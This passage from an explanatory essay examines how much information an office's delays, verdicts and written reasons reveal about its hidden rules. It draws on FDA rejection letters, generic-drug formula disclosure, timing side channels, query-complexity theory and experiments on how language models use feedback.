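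This count covers only drugs that won approval. The FDA's report to Congress also includes refusals and withdrawals. Among new molecular entities and biologics filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency acted on time for 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones, or 94% overall. Only four cases were late, and the figures are not broken down by verdict, so they do not show whether late decisions are more likely to be refusals. Ekterly, one of the two drugs whose approvals missed their dates in 2025, was still approved in the first round of review.

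Deadlines can also hide what is happening inside an institution. Eglovitch describes how the FDA lost staff in 2025 through early retirements, buyouts and layoffs, and how five people led its drug centre between the last month of the Biden administration and the end of the year. Anyone looking only at whether approvals met their goal dates would have seen little sign of this.

Goal dates also make silence less informative. Suppose a company starts with a 32% chance of refusal, in line with the preliminary first-round figures for standard applications. If both approvals and refusals usually come close to the goal date, nine months of silence is almost equally likely whether the application will be approved or refused, so the chance of refusal stays near 32%. Silence after the goal date is unusual, but it changes the odds of refusal only if late decisions are refusals more often than punctual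 ones.

The agency can also move the date. In November 2026 it extended its review of povetacicept, a kidney drug from Vertex Pharmaceuticals, from 30 November to 28 February. It had asked for information late in the review and treated Vertex's answer as a major amendment to the application. *FDA Extends Povetacicept Review in IgA Nephropathy to February 2027* (Hillenbrand, 2026) says the extension did not signal either approval or rejection. Vertex's shares still fell, according to Inquisitr's *FDA defers Vertex kidney drug decision for up to 3 months* (2026). Investors treated the delay as news, but they may not have thought approval less likely, because a drug that reaches the market three months later is worth less even if its approval is certain.

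A few weeks earlier, the agency had moved the date for mitapivat, a sickle cell drug from Agios Pharmaceuticals, also by three months. Brooks (2026), in *Mitapivat PDUFA Date for Sickle Cell Disease Extended to February 2027*, explains that the FDA was reviewing updated safety data to decide whether the drug needed a special safety programme. The stated reason revealed the agency's particular safety question about mitapivat, which could not be inferred from the length of the extension because it was the same in both cases.

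### Messages sent through a queue

Information theorists have calculated how much a queue's timing can convey when someone uses it to send messages. Suppose an applicant wants to communicate secretly with an observer who sees only when decisions leave an office. The applicant encodes a message in the timing of its applications, and the observer tries to decode it from the timing of the decisions. The office handles one file at a time, in order of arrival, and the random time it spends on each one makes the message harder to decode.

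Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, found the capacity of this channel. They showed that it is lowest when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which the time a job still needs does not depend on how long it has already taken. If the office can complete μ files per month and the applicant submits λ per month, the capacity for exponential service is

C(λ) = λ ln(μ/λ) nats per month,

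where a nat is 1.44 bits. Filing too rarely wastes time, and filing too often creates a queue that scrambles the gaps between submissions. The best rate is λ = μ/e, which keeps the office busy about 37% of the time. Each file then carries 1 nat, and the capacity is 1/e nats, or 0.53 bits, per average service time. Letting the sender see when decisions come out does not raise this limit.

The result does not transfer directly to an applicant who is studying an office. *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (Aptel and Tchamkerten, 2017) models a sender who chooses the arrival times and a receiver who infers the message from the departures. An applicant already knows when it filed its designs and wants to know why the office took as long as it did, but in this channel the service time is the noise. So 0.53 bits is not an upper limit on what a delay reveals about the office. One delay gave 3.2 bits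 when the clerks spent exactly a day on each requirement, and it would give none if the time they took were unrelated to the rule.

In *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival and Modified Service Times*, Ferrante, Quek and Win consider a case closer to an office's reply. Applications arrive at random, and a handler encodes a message by choosing how much longer to hold each one. With exponential service, the capacity is again 1/e nats per average service time, not counting the added delays, but reaching it requires keeping the queue almost constantly full. A clerk could in principle use these delays to signal covertly to an accomplice. The theorem does not measure what delays reveal when an office is merely slow with difficult files, because those delays do not encode a message.

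### Other applicants in the queue

*Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013) points out that when several people share a queue, each person's delay depends on the number, timing and size of the others' jobs. Applicants can therefore learn about one another from their own waiting times.

A delay is easiest to interpret when an office handles one file a day in order of arrival. An applicant whose file takes six days knows that five others were ahead of it. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) gives an example from home internet routers. Someone who sends a small test message to a household every 10 milliseconds will see replies slow down whenever a person there downloads a lot of data. Attackers have used the pattern of these delays to identify which web page the person was visiting.

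Gong and Kiyavash (2014), in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, calculated how much leaks under different ways of ordering the work. In their model, an ordinary user and an attacker share a server that completes one job per time slot. The user submits a job in each slot with some fixed probability, and the attacker tries to reconstruct exactly when. The results when the user rarely submits anything are:

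| How the server chooses the next job | Share of the user's pattern revealed |
|---|---|
| Longest queue first | All |
| First come, first served | All |
| Users take turns | All |
| Reserved slots, lent to the other user when idle | Half |
| Reserved slots, left empty when idle | None |

Gong and Kiyavash also proved that at least half of a rare user's pattern leaks under any fixed procedure that never leaves the server idle while jobs are waiting. Reserving slots prevents the leak completely but wastes some of the server's time.

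At higher traffic, a first-come-first-served queue reveals only part of the user's pattern. If the user submits a job in half of all slots, the pattern contains 1 bit per slot. The attacker can use only the remaining half of the server's capacity, so it submits a job every second slot. From each delay it learns whether the user submitted zero, one or two jobs since its previous job, but not in which slot a single job arrived. That count has an entropy of 1.5 bits, or 0.75 bits per slot. According to *A Covert Queueing Channel in Round Robin Schedulers* (2017), two users who cooperate can do slightly better, passing up to 0.81 bits per slot through such a queue.

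These attackers are in a much better position than most applicants. They know exactly how the server works, every job takes the same time, and they use nearly all of the server's spare capacity to probe it. A builder who files two designs a month can't observe daily changes in the office's queue. In a permit office, the "other user" is also many applicants, so a delay reveals their combined traffic but not who filed what. Several clerks working at different speeds would make even the combined traffic harder to infer.

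The information in a delay can be coarse. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes two programs sharing the part of Apple's M1 processor that runs neural networks. One program's requests normally took 153 microseconds, but took about 178 microseconds longer whenever the other program used the engine. Even the other program's smallest tasks caused almost the full slowdown, so the delay revealed when that program was active but not how much work it was doing. These delays could carry roughly 20 to 50 bits per second.

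An electronic exchange is more like the chip than the permit office, because a trading firm can send orders continuously and time the responses precisely. The firm could detect bursts of activity by other traders if their orders passed through the same queue. Even at a slow office, a large firm that filed a standard design every day could track the backlog and notice when competitors were unusually busy. It couldn't do this if the office answered every application on the thirtieth day after filing, because the delay would no longer depend on how many others had filed.

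## What written reasons and partial answers add

An office that answers every application on the thirtieth day reveals nothing by its timing, but it can still explain its decisions. If it attaches one of 16 error codes to each reply, the code can carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, four times the limit for a yes-or-no verdict. Text can carry far more. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LLM-as-a-Coach* that 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a mark from 1 to 10.

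These ceilings, like the one for delays, assume equally likely outcomes. If the office uses a catch-all code for 90% of its replies and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 codes, the choice of code has an entropy of only 0.86 bits. Most strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish that no office would send, and much of a real letter is boilerplate. A four-page form letter in which only five tick boxes vary carries at most 5 bits. Ye and colleagues describe the 17,600 bits as a limit on encoding and warn that the usable information can be much smaller.

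### Reasons and the hidden rule

Only part of a letter concerns the rule. For a verdict V with an accompanying text T, the information about the rule R splits as it did for delays:

I(R;V,T|x) = I(R;V|x) + I(R;T|V,x).

The last term is the information the text adds. The permit office's rule contains 20 bits, so even the longest letter cannot convey more than that about it. The rest of the letter might be the clerk's phrasing or measurements copied from the drawing.

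How close a reply comes to 20 bits depends on what the office writes and on the design it is judging. If the clerks make no mistakes, the average information about the rule is:

| What the office returns | Design that fails 2 possible requirements (bits) | Design that fails all 20 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.81 | 0.00002 |
| First broken requirement, in list order | 1.5 | 2 |
| Number of broken requirements | 1.5 | 3.2 |
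| Every broken requirement | 2 | 20 |

A design that fails every possible requirement is almost certain to be rejected, so the verdict alone reveals almost nothing about the rule. But if the clerks list every requirement in force that the design fails, their one reply reveals the whole rule.

If the office only approves or rejects, the system needs 20 submissions to be sure of the rule, each failing a single requirement. If the rejection letter names only the first fault, the system can start with the design that fails every requirement, then fix the named fault and resubmit until the office approves. That takes 11 submissions on average, one for each requirement in force and one for the final approval.

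An office that scores designs gives another kind of partial answer. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 20 measurements and the applicant doesn't know the weights. Each exact score supplies one equation, so finding the weights takes 20 well-chosen designs. If the office also breaks the score down by measurement, one design with no zero measurements is enough. Markets also give partial answers, such as filling only part of an order.

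All these figures assume that the applicant already has the list of 20 requirements. Written reasons, unlike a bare verdict, can introduce a requirement the applicant had never considered, such as a conservation rule about paint colour. If a domain-restricted system were rejected under that rule without explanation, it would look for a mechanical flaw. A sentence naming the rule would correct the system's assumptions as well as its estimates, but only if the system could interpret it. A numbered code would be easier to use, because the system could find by trial and error that code 7 disappears when the paint changes, even without information about why paint colour matters.

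### Rejection letters for new drugs

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter that describes the deficiencies and may recommend fixes. According to the FDA, most of the reasons involve safety and effectiveness, manufacturing, or bioequivalence, meaning whether a product delivers its drug to the body the same way as a reference product. For a long time the agency did not publish these letters when it issued them, so outsiders relied on what the companies chose to announce.

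In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff measured how much those announcements left out. They listed every reason in 61 letters that the agency had sent between August 2008 and June 2013, then checked whether each company's press release covered the same issues. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) reports that the letters contained 687 reasons, about 11 each, and that the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and the releases for another 13 matched none of the reasons in the letter. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, 19 had a press release that mentioned it.

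Suppose the agency had a list of 100 possible objections. A letter that named 11 of them could carry up to 47 bits of information, and a press release that named two could carry up to 12. The verdict alone carries less than 1 bit on average at recent approval rates. The first two figures overstate what the documents reveal about the agency, because objections tend to occur together and many of them have more to do with the drug than with the agency's standards. An applicant already knows the drug, so it learns mainly what the agency expects.

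Karst and Torrente, who write on a blog about FDA law, consider the statistics "largely uninformative". Lurie and his colleagues did not report how many of the 687 reasons were material, so the press releases may have covered more than 14% of the important ones. This is a fair objection to the 14% figure, but it applies less to the 13 undisclosed calls for new trials, since few requests take more of a company's time or money. The companies also chose which reasons to disclose, and they had a stake in that choice. Their press releases mentioned 59% of the calls for new trials but only 14% of all reasons, so a reader who treated the disclosed reasons as a random sample of the agency's objections would overestimate how often it asks for more trials.

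Companies reveal even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends earlier in the process, when it declines to review an application at all. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 of these letters in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021). The companies disclosed only 16 of the letters, and only 35 of the 644 reasons they contained. Scientific deficiencies accounted for 84.5% of all the reasons, so most of the undisclosed reasons were scientific.

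### Letters that everyone can read

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that drug developers had been "playing a guessing game" with the agency. The release contained less new information than its size suggests. All the letters concerned drugs that the agency later approved, and Eglovitch (2025) points out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that most were already public in those drugs' approval files. The main change was that the letters were now in a single database.

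In its next release, in September 2025, the FDA posted 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. Dickos and Butler (2026), in *CRL Release Update*, describe the releases as steady until April 2026, when a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer. The FDA then paused the releases. Fierce Biotech reported that 14 more letters appeared on 10 July 2026, days after the agency had confirmed the pause. BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) describes plans for a rule that would explicitly allow such disclosure. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency appeared to have paused again by November.

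Publishing a rejection letter lets everyone learn what only the applicant used to know. Before September 2025, a company could read its own rejection letters and many of those for drugs that the agency later approved. After that, it could also read letters about other companies' pending and withdrawn applications. Each additional letter adds less if it repeats the lessons of earlier ones.

Outside readers also lack the submission, which makes a bare verdict much less informative to them. In the permit office, the verdict on a design that fails two requirements gives its applicant 0.81 bits. A reader who knows that the design failed two requirements, but not which two, gets only 0.05 bits from the same verdict. But if the office writes in its letter that the treads are shallower than its minimum depth, any reader learns that the tread requirement is in force and gains 1 bit, even without seeing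 the drawing.

A reason is therefore much easier to share than a verdict, as long as readers can still understand it after redaction. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from its complete response letters but leaves the company's name. A reader may learn that the agency found a stability test inadequate without learning what the test was. In *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), the legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk calls non-approvals "a source of regulatory knowledge" and proposes that the agency write a short neutral summary wherever redactions make a letter unreadable. The European Medicines Agency already publishes reports on refusals, which Lenarczyk and her co-authors describe as more narrative than the FDA's raw letters.

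Opponents of publication also expect readers to learn from the letters. Karst and Torrente argued in 2015 that companies would use published letters to gain a competitive advantage. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say that publication has also made companies more forthcoming about rejections in their own announcements, since anyone can now compare a press release with the letter. Nobody has yet repeated Lurie's count for the new period to check this impression.

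### Matching a brand-name formula

Generic drugs provide a cleaner comparison, because a change in the law replaced the FDA's yes-or-no answers with detailed ones. A generic medicine that patients inject or put in their eyes or ears generally has to contain the same inactive ingredients as the brand-name product, in the same amounts. A manufacturer can send the FDA a proposed formula and ask whether it meets this standard. Until February 2026, the agency said only whether the formula passed or failed.

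*No More Needles in Haystacks* (Peterson, 2026) describes how, after a failure, manufacturers speculated about which ingredient was wrong, looked for precedents in earlier applications, and tried numerous alternatives or gave up. Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Sponsors Would Get More Info On Brand Inactive Ingredients*, a trade-press article about an earlier proposal, also refers to the manufacturers' "guesses". Neither gives the number of attempts, so they are evidence that companies guessed repeatedly, but not of how long the guessing took.

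A calculation shows why they might give up. Suppose a manufacturer knows which five inactive ingredients the brand contains, and each could be present in any of 20 distinguishable amounts. That gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible formulas, and identifying the right one takes 21.6 bits of information. A formula passes only if all five amounts are right, so each failure eliminates just one possibility, and the manufacturer would need 1.6 million attempts on average. If laboratory analysis of the brand product narrowed each ingredient to three candidate amounts, only 243 formulas would remain, but trying them all at two months per answer could still take 40 years.

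Section 6703 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, which became law on 3 February 2026, now requires the FDA to tell a manufacturer, on request, which ingredients differ from the brand's and, where an amount is wrong, by how much. In the example with 3.2 million formulas, a manufacturer told only which ingredients were wrong would need at most 20 submissions, because it could test all five amounts in parallel. If the agency also gives the size and direction of each error, the first reply reveals the entire formula and the second submission passes.

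The law also makes favourable answers more dependable. Peterson explains that once the FDA has found a formula to be the same, it can reverse that finding in only two cases. Either the brand's formula has changed and the agency deems the old one withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, or the agency discovers an error and notifies the manufacturer in writing. Before the law, a manufacturer had less assurance that a favourable answer would still hold when it filed its application.

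The manufacturer mostly learns another company's secret here, and only partly the regulator's rule. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, says that the act does not permit broader disclosure of trade secrets. But a manufacturer that proposes 10 milligrams of an ingredient and learns that this is 2 milligrams too much can work out the brand's amount by subtraction. PhRMA, the brand-name industry's trade association, had raised trade-secret concerns about the earlier proposal. *H.R. 1843* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress on the same subject, addressed this by declaring these disclosures "authorized by law". The generic industry's association estimates the benefit to the US health system at more than $800 million over ten years, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

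### Why explanations save so many attempts

The saving in the drug example comes from splitting one large problem into several small ones. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L steps, with n options at each step. They measure the difficulty of the task by the longest run of attempts in which each new attempt could still surprise a learner that had used all the earlier feedback. The third column below applies their results to five steps with 20 options each, as in the drug formula.

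| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows in proportion to | With L = 5 and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | nᴸ | 3,200,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | n × L | 100 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | a constant | 1 |

The figures in the last column ignore constant factors, so only their relative sizes matter. Knowing the position of the first mistake helps so much because the learner can settle the steps one at a time, in at most 20 attempts each, so the attempts add up across steps instead of multiplying.

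These results rest on three assumptions. The truth must be among the hypotheses the learner considers, the learner must be able to check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback, and the feedback must on average fit the truth at least as well as any rival hypothesis. Institutions can violate the last assumption without lying. An office might reject a design because its inspectors distrust a new material, but cite a minor drafting error because that is easier to defend on appeal. The applicant would correct the drawing, receive another rejection, and perhaps conclude that the office cares a great deal about drafting. A rejection without a reason would have given the applicant less information, but it would not have pointed to the wrong cause.

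### How well language models use reasons

Experiments with language models show a large gap between how long a reply is and how much it helps. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. In one set of tasks, a grader marked each answer against a list of requirements hidden from the model. Five models each attempted 30 of these tasks, and the researchers recorded the share of initially missed requirements that the models met in their best later attempt.

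| What the model received after a failure | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt each time) | 36.5% |
| Notice of failure only | 34.4% |
| Critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Both kinds of critique are text and can carry a similar maximum number of bits, but only a critic that has seen the requirements can pass on information about them. The other critic is like a consultant who has never dealt with the permit office and offers sensible general advice. This critic's advice helped no more than trying again from scratch.

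A failure notice that gives no reason is useful when the model can work out the cause itself. On two sets of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems when it was told that its earlier attempts had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. For two weaker models, the difference was at most 3.3 points. A capable model can often find a bug by rereading its own code, but it cannot find an unstated preference that way. Similarly, a domain-restricted system would probably be good at diagnosing a rejection caused by weak steel and poor at diagnosing one caused by a planning policy.

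Models also fail to act on clear reasons. In one case from Yen and colleagues, a model told to act as a strength coach for women received a request from a player on a men's netball team. It correctly refused, but was told in feedback that the refusal had to cite the user's gender explicitly. The model reworded its answer but kept citing the team instead, and failed all five attempts. Of 842 revisions across four sets of tasks, 44% addressed all of the feedback and 22% addressed none. Some revisions fixed every stated fault but still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met.

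On the programming tasks, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the attempt that had just failed, while Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examined this kind of repetition in six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems. In one test, the models chose among four actions. They gave one action a probability of 0.06 before it failed, and 0.54 after a record of the failed attempt and its error message was added to their context.

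Gumaan traced most of the effect to copying. Language models tend to repeat text they have recently read, and the record contained the failed action word for word. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the presence of the action alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the action did not help. Deleting the failed attempt was even worse, because it returned the model to the same situation in which it had made the mistake. The best remedy in these tests was to keep a description of what went wrong but leave out the action itself, which removed 76% of the effect.

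A rejection can give such a model information about the rule and still make its next submission worse. The same remedy may not suit more capable models. When Yen and colleagues replaced a model's full record of earlier attempts with a summary, success rates barely changed on programming tasks but fell by 14 percentage points on a set of medical questions.

Training a model on written feedback, so that it keeps the lessons, has also produced far smaller gains than the ceilings would suggest. Ye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model once on marks from 1 to 10 and once on written advice that a second model drew from the same marking criteria. The advice had a ceiling in bits over 5,000 times that of the marks. The model's average score on a held-out test rose from 78.1 to 79.2 with marks and to 80.0 with advice.

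## How many submissions it takes to learn a rule

A system needs a minimum number of replies to learn a rule, however well it uses them. When an office returns only a yes-or-no verdict on each submission, n submissions have 2ⁿ possible outcomes. The system cannot distinguish rules that would have produced the same verdicts, so n verdicts can separate at most 2ⁿ rules, and learning a rule of K bits takes at least K submissions. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (2010) uses the same count to show that a class of rules can be learned from few yes-or-no queries only if the class is small.

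The number of submissions it takes to identify a hidden rule is its *query complexity*. A learner that chooses its submissions at random and tolerates a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer can beat the lower bound by at most one submission, according to Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*. If each reply can take m forms, n replies carry at most n log₂ m bits. *Re-Search* (2026), which has language models play a questioning game, proves this for noisy answers and for questions that depend on earlier answers. The proof sets no minimum, so an extra question may add no information.

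### Rules that meet the bound and rules that miss it

Suppose an office requires handrails to meet a minimum height, which could be any of 1,000 levels. The system submits a handrail at the middle level. Approval means the minimum is no higher than that, rejection means it is higher, and either way about 500 levels remain. Repeating this with the remaining levels finds the minimum within ten submissions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A seller's lowest acceptable price is the same kind of rule.

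Suppose an office accepts exactly one of 2²⁰ possible designs, like a combination lock. This rule takes only 20 bits to specify, but the system may need 1,048,575 submissions to learn it because each rejection rules out only one design, as with the brand-name drug formula. The office's first verdict gives only about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

The system can reach the bound only if it can keep finding submissions with a roughly even chance of approval. It can always find one when learning the handrail rule, but with the combination lock it can't until only two designs are left.

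### Solving the permit office

With even odds on each of the permit office's 20 possible requirements, what a verdict reveals depends on how many of them the design fails:

| Requirements failed | Chance of approval | Information in the verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The best plan is to file 20 designs, each failing a different requirement and meeting the other 19. Each verdict gives 1 bit that the others don't, so the plan meets the bound exactly. A system that always files designs with ten faults will almost always get rejections and learn almost nothing from them.

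Better prior knowledge does not always shorten the plan. If each requirement had a 90% chance of being in force, only 9.4 bits would be left to learn. But a design that failed one untested requirement would pass only 10% of the time, and one that failed more would pass even less often. Each verdict could therefore give at most 0.47 bits, so the system would still need 20 submissions.

If each requirement had only a 5% chance of being in force, the rule would contain 5.7 bits, and a design that failed 13 requirements would have about an even chance of approval. An approval would show that none of the 13 was in force. Bshouty traces this method, called group testing, to Robert Dorfman's 1943 work on screening American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood from many men and test the mixture, and a negative result would clear the whole group. When at most d of n items are positive,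 the number of tests needed grows in proportion to d log n, which is far below n if positives are rare.

### Verdicts with errors

If a clerk records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, each verdict carries at most 0.53 bits, as calculated earlier. To be nearly certain of a 20-bit rule, the system then needs at least 20/0.53, or about 38 submissions. The simplest plans need more:

| Plan for the 20 test designs | Submissions | Chance of learning the whole rule |
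|---|---|---|
| File each design once | 20 | 12% |
| File each design seven times and take the majority verdict | 140 | 95% |
| Refile each design until one verdict leads by three | 75 on average | 97% |

Refiling a drawing until one verdict leads by three works better than refiling it a fixed number of times, because the system makes extra submissions only when the verdicts conflict. Both plans assume that the clerk's errors are independent. If the office looks up its earlier decision and copies it, refiling the same drawing gives no new information, and the system would have to submit a different design that fails the same requirement.

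Errors are especially damaging to the search for a minimum height, because one wrong verdict permanently eliminates the half that contains the true level. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the ten-step search succeeds only about 35% of the time. A more robust method assigns every level a probability. After each verdict, the system multiplies each level's probability by 0.9 if the verdict fits that level and by 0.1 if not, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It next submits the height that divides the total probability most evenly. A wrong verdict lowers the true level's probability, but later verdicts can raise it again. The bound for this search is about 19 submissions.

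### Approval or knowledge

The 20 test designs bring about ten rejections on average, while 20 designs that meet every requirement bring none. Whether the tests are worthwhile depends on how much the applicant will build. Let c be the cost of a rejection, w the cost of meeting an unnecessary requirement in one design, and M the number of designs still to file, including the next one. Dropping a requirement from the next design costs c/2 on average, because there is an even chance of rejection. There is also an even chance that the requirement was unnecessary, in which case the applicant saves w on all M designs. The test therefore pays off if

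Mw > c.

If a rejection costs $5,000 and an unneeded fire rating adds $100 to each stair, a builder should test whether the rating is required by filing a stair without it, but only if they have more than 50 stairs to file. A system rewarded only for its next approval will never run this test, however many stairs its owner plans to build.

In *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, Brukhim, Dudik and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly makes a choice and receives a noisy score for it. The learner may aim to keep its total shortfall small while learning, or to have a nearly optimal choice at the end. They prove guarantees for both goals by bounding the number of poor choices the learner makes. A learner with the second goal can make more poor choices along the way, as a builder can during a trial period before a large project.

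### What makes a class of rules hard to learn

Learning theorists call a submission that gets a yes-or-no verdict a *membership query*, because the learner is asking whether an item belongs to a hidden set. The learner knows which rules are possible, chooses each query, and must find a rule that gives the right verdict on every item. *Quantum versus Classical Learnability* credits this model to the computer scientist Dana Angluin.

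A learner can also propose an entire rule, which is called an *equivalence query*. The answer is either a confirmation or a counterexample, meaning an item the rule gets wrong. This can reveal far more than submitting a single item. For the office that accepts one design in a million, a learner could propose that it rejects everything, and the counterexample would be the acceptable design. Few institutions answer such queries, but some tests of language models allow them, including the one in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), where models infer hidden Python functions.

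Theorists also use other measures, because the number of bits in a rule does not determine how many membership queries it takes to find the rule. The *teaching dimension* of a class of rules is the number of examples that a helpful teacher who knows the answer would need to single out the hardest rule in the class. A teacher can convey any minimum height with two examples, the lowest handrail that passes and the highest that fails. A learner without a teacher takes ten submissions because it must first find those two heights.

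The teaching dimension of the combination lock is 1, because the teacher only has to show the acceptable design. A learner without a teacher has to find that design, and the *exclusion dimension* measures how hard this is. It is the number of verdicts the learner must see, in the worst case, from a pattern that no rule in the class would produce before at most one rule still fits. For the lock, the worst such pattern is a rejection of every design, and the learner must see 1,048,575 rejections before only one possibility is left.

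| Possible rules | Bits | Teaching dimension | Exclusion dimension | Submissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum height among 1,000 levels | 9.97 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Any set of 20 requirements | 20 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| One acceptable design among 2²⁰ | 20 | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

The larger of the two dimensions is called the *extended teaching dimension*, which *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) attributes to Hegedűs. Call it E. For a class of N rules, Bshouty gives the bounds

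max(E, log₂ N) ≤ submissions needed ≤ (E / log₂ E) log₂ N + E.

The lower bound equals the true number in all three rows of the table. The upper bounds are about 22, 113 and 2,100,000. Some classes need nearly as many submissions as the upper bound allows, so no formula that uses only E and N could improve on it much.

### Chosen and unchosen submissions

These counts assume that the learner picks its submissions. A learner that only observes what other people file may have to wait much longer. If each design in the permit office had a 50% chance of meeting each requirement, it would fail about ten. The average verdict would give about 0.026 bits, so the learner would need at least 780 random designs to learn a rule it could learn from 20 chosen ones.

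The advantage is smaller when every question is reasonably informative. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies language models from their one-word answers to short prompts. With two answers to each question, the method named the right model this often:

| Number of questions | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.0% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 87.9% |

The selection procedure repeatedly added the question that most raised the probability of the true model. It used half of each model's answers to choose questions and the other half for scoring. Because both halves came from the same models, the advantage is probably smaller for models outside the group.

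### Adaptive and fixed plans

An adaptive plan chooses each submission after seeing the earlier replies, while a fixed plan lists them all in advance. For the permit office, a fixed plan works just as well, because the 20 test designs do not depend on one another's results. To find the minimum height, a fixed plan needs 999 submissions. A plan that left out a handrail at level 400, for example, could not distinguish a minimum of 400 from one of 401.

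A fixed plan can still be faster if replies are slow. If an office takes three months to reply, the adaptive search for a minimum height takes two and a half years, while filing 999 applications together would take three months. Plans with a few rounds fall in between. The system could file applications for 31 evenly spaced heights, which divide the range into 32 blocks of at most 32 levels, and then test 31 heights within the right block. That takes 62 submissions and six months.

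Finding the best adaptive plan can be computationally hard. Bshouty cites a proof by Hyafil and Rivest that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A simple alternative is to always file the design that splits the remaining rules most evenly. This takes at most ln N (the natural logarithm of N) times as many submissions as the best plan. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a substantially better factor in general.

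For the permit office's million rules, ln N is about 14, but the even-split method does much better than this guarantee and finds the 20-submission plan. The main difficulty is the size of the lists. Comparing every possible design with every possible rule takes about a trillion checks for the first submission alone, and with 60 requirements the list of rules would exceed 10¹⁸. A practical system has to use the structure of the problem, for example by testing requirements one at a time.

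### Predicting verdicts without knowing the rule

A system may be able to predict an office's verdicts long before it can identify the rule. An ideal predictor could list every rule consistent with the verdicts so far and, for each new design, predict the verdict that most of those rules give. Each time it is wrong, at least half the rules on the list were wrong too, and it deletes them. A predictor that starts with N rules therefore makes at most log₂ N errors, provided the true rule is among them and the office applies it without mistakes.

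This *halving argument* works for any sequence of designs, including designs that other people choose. In the permit office, the predictor makes at most 20 errors, however many designs arrive. With the combination lock, it makes at most one, because it predicts rejection every time and is wrong only when someone files the acceptable design. A system could therefore forecast almost perfectly while having almost no information about which design the office would accept.

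The argument limits how many errors the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. If builders file only standard stairs for ten years, the predictor may make no errors until someone files a spiral staircase, and then make several in a week. Clerical mistakes also break the guarantee, because a single wrong verdict can remove the true rule from the list. Lowering the weight of rules that disagree with a verdict, instead of deleting them, avoids this problem, though the predictor makes a few more errors.

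The predictor also needs to see the verdict on every design, whatever it predicted. In a problem theorists call *apple tasting*, the learner sees only some of the outcomes. It examines apples one by one and learns whether each was good only if it chooses to taste it. If it wrongly passes over a good apple, it never finds out. A drug regulator has the same problem, because it can observe how an approved drug performs in general use, but not how a rejected one would have performed.

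A system that submits applications gets more feedback, because it sees rejections as well as approvals. It loses this advantage if it submits only designs it expects to pass. If it wrongly believes that the office requires a fire rating and includes one in every design, no verdict will correct that belief. Occasionally submitting a design it expects to fail would reveal the error.

### How close language models come to the bound

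In Twenty Questions, a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions, which makes the game a convenient test of how well language models choose queries. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, hid one of the world's 40 largest cities, which takes 5.32 bits to specify. Their best small model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers, needed 7.1 questions on average when it could see which cities remained, gaining 0.78 bits per question. Without the list, it found the city in 93% of games and needed 14.9 questions on average, gaining 0.42 bits per question. The version that did not reason won only 10% of games without the list, even with 30 questions.

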